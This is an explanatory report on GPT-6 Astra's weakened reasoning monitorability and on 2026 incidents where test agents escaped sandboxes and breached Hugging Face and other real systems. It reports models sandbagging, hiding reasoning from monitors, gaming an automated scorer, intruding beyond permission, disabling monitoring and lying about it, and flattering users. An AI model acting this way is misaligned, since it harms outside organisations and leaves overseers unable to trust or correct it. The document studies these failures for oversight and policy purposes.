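Astra's actions, taken alone, were easier to monitor than Sol's, but in one test, where both models had to leak confidential figures, this was because Astra hid them less skilfully. Monitors that had access to both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra than on Sol. That result is the most relevant to real use, because OpenAI's own monitoring system has access to both.

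OpenAI and AISI also measured what Astra could do if it tried to avoid monitoring:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about its form or content (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Samples that followed a constraint on the reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
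| Deliberate wrong answers detected from the reasoning, when the model had instructions to evade detection (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

The controllability figures come from tests that pair an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. It evidently didn't need written reasoning for that question, so a monitor reading the text would have learned nothing about how it reached the answer.

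The rise was a surprise because OpenAI had previously reported that larger models were somewhat better at controlling their reasoning, but that this control fell quickly with more post-training. In Astra, it increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and was still investigating the cause at release. AISI's maths figure may be inflated, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

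Models can give wrong answers on purpose, which weakens any argument that a model is safe because it scores badly. OpenAI told both models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on 400 questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Sol's reasoning revealed the sandbagging even when Sol was told to hide it, while Astra's usually did not. Monitoring actions hardly helps, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on these questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging if the model attempted it.

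These experiments measure whether a model can hide its reasoning, and most give little evidence of whether it is inclined to. OpenAI had usually told Astra to hide its reasoning, so Oleksandr Yaremchuk of Manifold Security went too far in claiming, in TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*, that it does so in the majority of tested cases. When Astra was told to underperform and knew about the monitor, but wasn't told to evade it, the monitor caught it about as often as before.

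In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, which Astra seldom did unprompted, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned that a monitor was reading the reasoning, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every one.

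Access to actions also helped in most of the sabotage tests. A specialised monitor with access to everything missed almost nothing, but OpenAI had set it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. The production system has to rank its alerts, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering top-priority alerts, which page the security team.

The most reassuring finding comes from a test using maths problems too hard for Astra to solve without writing out its reasoning. The problems took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and OpenAI told it to work on them secretly while writing software. A monitor that could see Astra's reasoning and actions detected the maths every time. OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra cannot hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls that claim unjustified. The monitor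 was looking specifically for irrelevant maths, which is easier than spotting an unknown scheme, so the experiment supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's.

People outside OpenAI often see less of a model's reasoning than the company's monitors do. In AISI's tests, developers using Astra through OpenAI's interface could receive summaries of its reasoning, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. AISI could generally follow the raw reasoning text, although Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and more of its phrases were unclear. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

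### What is known about Astra's design

On 1 September 2026, two days before the release, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth in part of its architecture. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", according to Hindustan Times. But Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of recurrent depth so that the reasoning stayed legible. On that account, the dispute is over how much recurrent depth Astra uses and what effect it has.

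OpenAI's system card confirms the fall in monitorability but does not describe the architecture. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes do not account for the difference in controllability. That statement does not cover Astra's greater ability to reason without writing, which OpenAI found to be correlated with the rise in controllability. In November, OpenAI reported that some architectural changes do improve this ability. The public evidence therefore doesn't settle how much of Astra's lower monitorability comes from its design, and a standard transformer might have shown some of the same decline just by being more capable.

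OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing Astra anyway. The company's tests found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI had also extended monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. The most worrying results came largely from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitors. The company regards alignment, a model's underlying tendency to act as its developer intends, as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

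The first of these reasons depends partly on the ability that has weakened, because OpenAI judged how far to trust Astra's good behaviour partly by how often its chain of thought included suspicions that it was being tested. A model that writes less may leave more of those suspicions out. There is also some evidence against the claim that models evade monitoring mainly when instructed to. OpenAI later disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

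At the launch, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would not accept a loss of monitoring beyond a certain level and would "withhold scaling" until it had regained enough confidence. The system card contains a similar promise but no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it or whether a later model has crossed it.

### What interpretability can add

A model has activations whether or not it writes out its reasoning, so analysing them could help when the chain of thought is empty or misleading. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that looks for a particular property in the activations. If **h** is the list of activations at some layer, a simple probe computes **w** · **h** + *b* and reports the property as present when the result passes a threshold. Researchers fit the weights **w** and the constant *b* to examples already labelled for the property, such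 as statements known to be true or false. A trained probe adds little computation and can run while the model works.

If researchers suspect that a pattern in the activations represents a patient's opinion, they can also weaken the pattern and see whether the diagnosis changes. This tests directly whether the pattern affects the diagnosis, which nobody can do just by reading the chain of thought.

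Neither probes nor interventions can certify that a model is safe. A probe detects the property it was trained on, or something that happened to occur alongside it in the training examples. For deception, most examples have to come from models that someone told to lie, and a model that deceives without being told to might not produce the same pattern. Like a test that finds no failures, a probe that finds no deception is therefore weak evidence of safety. An intervention can show that one pattern affects an answer, but not that researchers have found every pattern that does. To rule out a hidden motive, they would need a nearly complete account of the computation, which nobody has for a frontier model.

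The work also requires access to a model's internals. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies can't run a probe or repeat the developer's analysis.

In September, OpenAI listed activation monitoring among the alternatives it was investigating, along with "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. In November, Pachocki still described a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as a milestone for the industry to reach. For now, interpretability can provide evidence for or against a particular claim about a model, such as whether it recognised a test, but it is not ready to replace written reasoning as the main evidence about what a model is trying to do.

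### Why companies would have to act together

In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. By August, Mikita Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's written reasoning. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's research leaders have since said preserving monitorability "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI". However, the company has dismissed Balesni and two colleagues who had campaigned for such a commitment, citing their handling of sensitive information.

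A company that kept its models readable while its rivals did not would bear the whole cost. If a looped design really needs 50% less computing power for the same performance, a rival using it can serve twice as many customers with the same chips, or ten times as many if it needs 90% less. The cautious company's customers would pay more, while the benefit would be shared by everyone an uncontrolled agent might harm. The company also wouldn't stop other developers from building opaque models. According to Kahn, several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they expected competitors to copy the technique and take it further.

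An agreement would remove much of this disadvantage if companies could define its terms. A ban on looped designs would be simple to state, but it would not cover reasoning that moves inside a standard model as the model grows more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard and said it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

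According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki proposed in November that developers commit not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until their ability to monitor models had reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity is a plausible warning sign because OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that companies use different training data and split text into tokens differently, so their scores may not be comparable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi adds that perplexity measures only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture", though he still considers it useful.

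A minimum score on shared monitorability tests would address the problem more directly. When OpenAI asked Astra to appear more monitorable in a coding test, the model seemed unable to do so, although it could make itself less monitorable. If this holds for other models and tests, it would be hard for a model to fake a passing score. A developer could still tune its model to the tests, so someone would have to keep writing new ones.

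Companies would also need a way to check that rivals were complying, but they keep their architectures secret even from the outside evaluators they let in. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), companies already file monitorability reports with the EU AI Office under Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A regulator that receives such reports from several companies could compare them without passing one firm's designs to another.

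Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to avoid a cheaper technology can look like a cartel. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the accord of 29 September 2026 may help, because it says the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord is voluntary, and it is unclear whether it would protect the companies in court.

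## When models under test reached real systems

By July 2026 OpenAI had monitors that could read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on the tests in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that models in their tests had also targeted real systems.

### What OpenAI was testing

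OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company switched off its misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part.

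Each agent worked in a sandbox without a direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from a shared internal server. The server could reach the internet, and agents could write to it as well as read from it.

### Warnings in May and June

Agents had started misusing the package server two months earlier. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the server, but wrote a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent with a missing file left a note on the server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents were using it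 to get online. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access around then.

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before. Their activity crashed it on 4 July, and OpenAI discovered only then how much control they had. It rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw they had used, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

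The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Others at the company had seen the board in May and again in June, but that knowledge did not reach the people who restarted the tests.

### The attack

On 8 July agents got back online through a different, previously unknown flaw, and one of them started a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

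Many of these agents were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got the flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

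In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had gone to Hugging Face to steal test solutions. Hugging Face's investigators reached the same conclusion, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues, who read over a thousand transcripts, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Their explanation is more troubling than a shortcut to the answers, because these agents already had the answers and were trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In every case they saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer and did not mention fooling people.

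On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins already exposed online and posted them to the board. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers run their commands. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single server process to having administrator access in several clusters of machines. In all, they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

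Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the others' activity was "clearly unethical". Other agents recognised that they had no permission but joined anyway because they thought the research would help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined it.

### How long it took to find the source

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, with the help of AI tools that sort through its security alerts. It removed the attackers and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff had to use an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

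On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its research network, where agents had gained administrator access to a cluster. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel them. It had already cancelled some because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

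OpenAI learned what its agents were doing to another company 12 days after they returned to the internet and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting in May. It told the public the next day. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to several warnings that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

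Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, published their findings the same day. They had spent six days in total at OpenAI, unpaid. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or check OpenAI's own report, so the public account of the warnings OpenAI missed comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

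### Similar incidents at Anthropic and AISI

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler puts the number of affected runs at six. The models were doing hacking exercises in an environment run by the security company Irregular, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). They mistook real systems they found online for part of the exercise. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest incident dated from April and that Anthropic didn't find it until its search in July.

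OpenAI's models had the same problem in Irregular's environment. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real website. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August, along with its models' part in the AISI incident.

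AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It named the simulated networks they could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI found that agents targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 unsanctioned actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions and another company's models took the rest. In one of its two, Sol reused an access token that the other company's agent had left in public view. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

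| Incident | Date in 2026 | Cause | Delay before detection | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a shared server | 12 days until OpenAI made the connection | 1 day |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | April to July | Contractor's environment left open to the internet by mistake | Up to about three months | 6 days |
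| OpenAI's model at a real website | Not public; Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Same contractor and type of mistake, and a fictional target with a real website's name | Not public | 6 days after Irregular told OpenAI |
| Agents tested by AISI | 25–28 July | Internet access on purpose, with no clear rules for using it | Up to 3 days | About a week |

In AISI's tests, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14%. But the runs repeated only two exercises with a handful of models, so they are weak evidence of how often agents would misbehave on other tasks. Six of Anthropic's runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AISI counted attempts and Anthropic counted break-ins. Anthropic runs so many tests that even this low rate led to three breaches.

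These are only the incidents that someone found, so a company that searches its logs thoroughly may look worse than one that doesn't. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Why containment failed

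A test of dangerous abilities has to use a capable model without the safeguards that would stop it from showing those abilities. OpenAI later found that using the system prompt and harness from its products could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Testing with these protections may also hide some of what a model can do for an attacker who removes them.

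Some safeguards don't affect the measurement, though. For example, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff does not make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from the incident. Better monitoring would also have helped only if someone had been ready to act on it. The alert on 27 June reached the right people, and they decided to let the run continue.

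Isolation is hard to verify because a sandbox usually needs some connection to the outside. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but the package server gave the agents an indirect route. After the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed on 6 July, but two days later agents got through another way. Testers can check every route they know about and still miss an undiscovered flaw. The models in these tests were being tested because they were good at finding such flaws.

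Irregular's environment had a simpler fault that a routine check could have caught. Because several developers relied on the same contractor, its mistake exposed outsiders to models from more than one company. Shared contractors save money and bring experience that each developer would otherwise have to build itself. They also make it easier to fix a problem for everyone once someone finds it, but nobody noticed this one for months.

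OpenAI's training also encouraged the behaviour. When the company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the experimental model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around a task, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Customers want agents that keep trying when a task is hard. But in ExploitGym, the agents kept trying at tasks that may have had no legitimate solution, and they had far more computing time than OpenAI's products allow.

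### What the remedies cost

OpenAI said in its first statement that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. Some research was slowly resuming, while other work was waiting for security upgrades.

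Some of the remedies will slow research for as long as they are in place. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It expects staff to pause the work after the most serious kind of alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With tens of thousands of agents running, even a low rate of false alarms could interrupt research often.

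Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. Stopping evaluations protects outsiders, but the developer then knows less about what its models can do. If training continues in the meantime, the next model may be ready before anyone has measured its hacking ability.

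Another remedy is to simulate the internet, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, though the results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is in a simulation. Clearer instructions take less work. In that test, an explicit ban on using the internet prevented most of Astra's attacks on outside software, but even rare attacks would be unacceptable on the real internet.

In September OpenAI paused training again and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither company stopped for long. Anthropic was assessing Claude Mythos 5.2 by November, and in December AISI published its test of GPT-6.2 Astra against a simulated company network. So high-risk cyber testing had resumed within five months of the attack on Hugging Face.

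### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI used a flawed environment without proper oversight to test models it knew to be dangerous. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it strictly controlled such tests.

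Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He alleges that, besides Hugging Face, its agents targeted foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Without details of the 80-plus cases, outsiders can't tell how many resembled the Hugging Face attack and how many were minor.

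OpenAI replied that every major lab faces the problem. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI partly support this. But the known incidents at Anthropic came from a contractor's open connection, while OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing the package server and let them continue. The reply may even help Bonta, because a careful lab should expect a problem that every lab faces.

The warnings in May and June are the strongest evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack of some kind. A company can foresee that agents will try to escape without knowing which flaw they will use. OpenAI calls the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and can point out in its defence that the agents used previously unknown flaws and that no group of agents had done anything like this before.

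The claim about culture is harder to establish. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. That is consistent with pressure to move fast, but also with a security team that thought it had fixed an ordinary software flaw. Internal messages about that decision, and about the 27 June decision to let the run continue, could show which explanation is right. No court has yet tested any of the allegations.

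## How release schedules limit the time for checking

Haste may or may not explain why OpenAI restarted its tests so soon in July, but checking a model thoroughly takes weeks. Running the tests takes only part of that time. People also have to read the results, fix the problems they find and test the model again, while rivals carry on with their own releases.

### How long a round of testing takes

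Suppose evaluators write 40 tasks, repeat each one 10 times and allow 20 hours per run. That makes 40 × 10 × 20 = 8,000 run-hours. With 50 runs going at once, the round takes 160 hours, or about a week. Allowing 20 hours per run is realistic for a strong agent. OpenAI reports that when its experts told GPT-6 Astra to break into a hardened web browser, the model took 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser they had given it lacked some of the public version's protections, so they had Astra adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

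If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs on some task, ten repeats will all look clean about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Evaluators need 59 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once.

| Test plan | Run-hours | Time with 50 parallel runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 10 repeats, 20 hours a run | 8,000 | about 7 days |
| The same, with runs of 40 hours | 16,000 | about 13 days |
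| The same as the first, with 59 repeats | 47,200 | about 39 days |

Isolating and supervising the runs is a bigger obstacle than computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy test cost about $11 an hour, so 8,000 run-hours would cost less than $90,000. A developer could start all 400 runs at once and finish in 20 hours, but each run needs its own sealed environment, and someone has to respond when a monitor raises an alert.

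It is harder to add people than computers. If a reviewer needs an hour for each transcript, 400 runs will keep ten reviewers busy for a week. Another AI model can do much of the grading, but human reviewers still had to remove GPT-5.4's cheating from METR's results. Reviewers also need the right expertise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

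A model that fails its tests has to be repaired and tested again. If running the tests takes *R* weeks, grading takes *G* and a repair takes *F*, a model that fails *k* rounds before it passes needs (*k* + 1)(*R* + *G*) + *kF* weeks. With one week for each step, a model that passes at the first attempt needs two weeks, one that fails once needs five, and one that fails twice needs eight. Developers can save time by repeating only the failed tasks. That is reasonable if they have only added a filter outside the model, but further training changes the weights and may alter behaviour on tasks that the model had already passed.

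A developer can also save time by assuming that a model has dangerous capabilities before tests settle the question. OpenAI treated Astra as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while acknowledging that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. This works if strong safeguards are ready, but the developer still has to test them. The main drawback is that some users get needless refusals.

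### How much time developers allow

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If rivals release on schedule, each week of delay shortens a developer's time in the lead by a week. A typical leader that spent five weeks on testing and one repair would have about two weeks left at the top. A model can sell well without leading an index, so the lost time overstates the commercial loss for some companies.

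Developers can start testing a model before it is finished by using checkpoints, the versions saved during training. But results for an early checkpoint may not hold for the final model, so the most relevant evidence can only come late, when the release date may be near.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to assess its newest models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This claim is plausible for short questions that a computer can mark, but much less plausible for long agent tasks or for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

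Testing windows were still short in 2026. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and only two of them included high-throughput access to a version with visible reasoning. In two days, an evaluator running 50 runs in parallel could complete 100 of the 400 runs in the example above, but would have no time left to read them. AISI finished four short tests related to Astra's monitorability but did not complete the tests of Astra working as an agent. The unfinished tests were probably the most important ones, because AISI had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning became harder to follow in the later steps of a long task. Even the 30-day window for US government testing is shorter than the five weeks that one failed round would take.

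A few AI releases are not enough to establish whether deadlines lead to worse decisions. Drug regulation offers more cases, because a 1992 law led to deadlines for the US Food and Drug Administration to review new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the two months before a deadline. The odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for these drugs as for drugs approved at other times, and the odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind were 4.4 times as high. The first estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because withdrawals are rare.

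FDA staff disputed the data and the finding in a letter to the journal, and the researchers defended their conclusion in a reply. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than the exact ratios. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Hurry may not fully explain this, since difficult applications may be the ones that take until the deadline. The comparison with AI is also loose, because the FDA worked to deadlines set from outside, while an AI company usually sets its own release date and can move it.

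### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, about every ten weeks. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released a version that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

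The cause lay in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor answers that agree with the user. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). This is a good reason to retest a model after combining changes that each passed testing separately.

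OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally showed good results, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, a trial comparing two versions, seemed to like it. But neither kind of test measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but neither had led to a test that a new version had to pass.

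OpenAI then had to weigh its testers' unease against the favourable numbers. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

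OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline, and more time spent on the same tests would not have exposed the problem. But the testers' doubts were a reason to write a new test, which would have delayed the update. If a company will delay a release only for a bad test score, anyone with doubts has to produce that score, which may take weeks.

OpenAI promised to change this by treating behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, in some cases, let volunteers try a version early. These changes are sensible, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promises, because a version it holds back for such reasons may never become public.

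Lawsuits have since made agreeable chatbots more expensive for their makers. In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories warned 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its complaint cites the company's April 2025 statement about GPT-4o, according to PPC Land. The state also accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

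On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they allege the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that can reinforce dangerous beliefs and encourage users to harm themselves or others. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* adds that the states accuse OpenAI of weakening safeguards for revenue and misleading users about the adequacy of its safety testing. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. No court has yet established that the allegations are true, and they cover far more than an update that lasted less than a week.

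The lawsuits do little to deter companies from releasing products too soon, because any penalty comes long after the companies have made money from them. Florida sued more than 13 months after the update. Its suit also uses OpenAI's statement, which gives companies a reason to say less about their next mistake.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter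 security requirements and promised tests by government agencies and outside organisations.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also wrote a test based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave the models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted other systems nearby that they had no permission to touch. Sol went after those systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

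The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the public warning. A limited set of organisations got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

A written threshold did delay a major release, which the testers' unease about GPT-4o had not done. The delay gave OpenAI time to strengthen safeguards, but customers were using Astra while parts of the checking were unfinished. OpenAI was still investigating why Astra had become better at controlling its written reasoning, and AISI was still studying whether Astra attacked outside software only because it thought the setting was fake. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured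 the tests wrongly. This doesn't prove that the release was a mistake, since some questions would remain after any delay.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is better evidence than the delay to Astra that OpenAI can stop a release, because the company gave up a planned release rather than postponing it until the safeguards were ready. It also fits the company's promise after GPT-4o that bad behaviour would block a release.

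However, the circumstances made stopping easier. Astra had gone on sale less than a month before, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell. The Hugging Face attack had also given OpenAI more to lose by releasing another model that might exceed its permissions. And this time OpenAI had test results showing the problem, whereas its testers in 2025 had only an impression. A company under pressure will probably find it easier to act on a failed test than on a suspicion, and shorter testing windows leave more problems suspected but unconfirmed.

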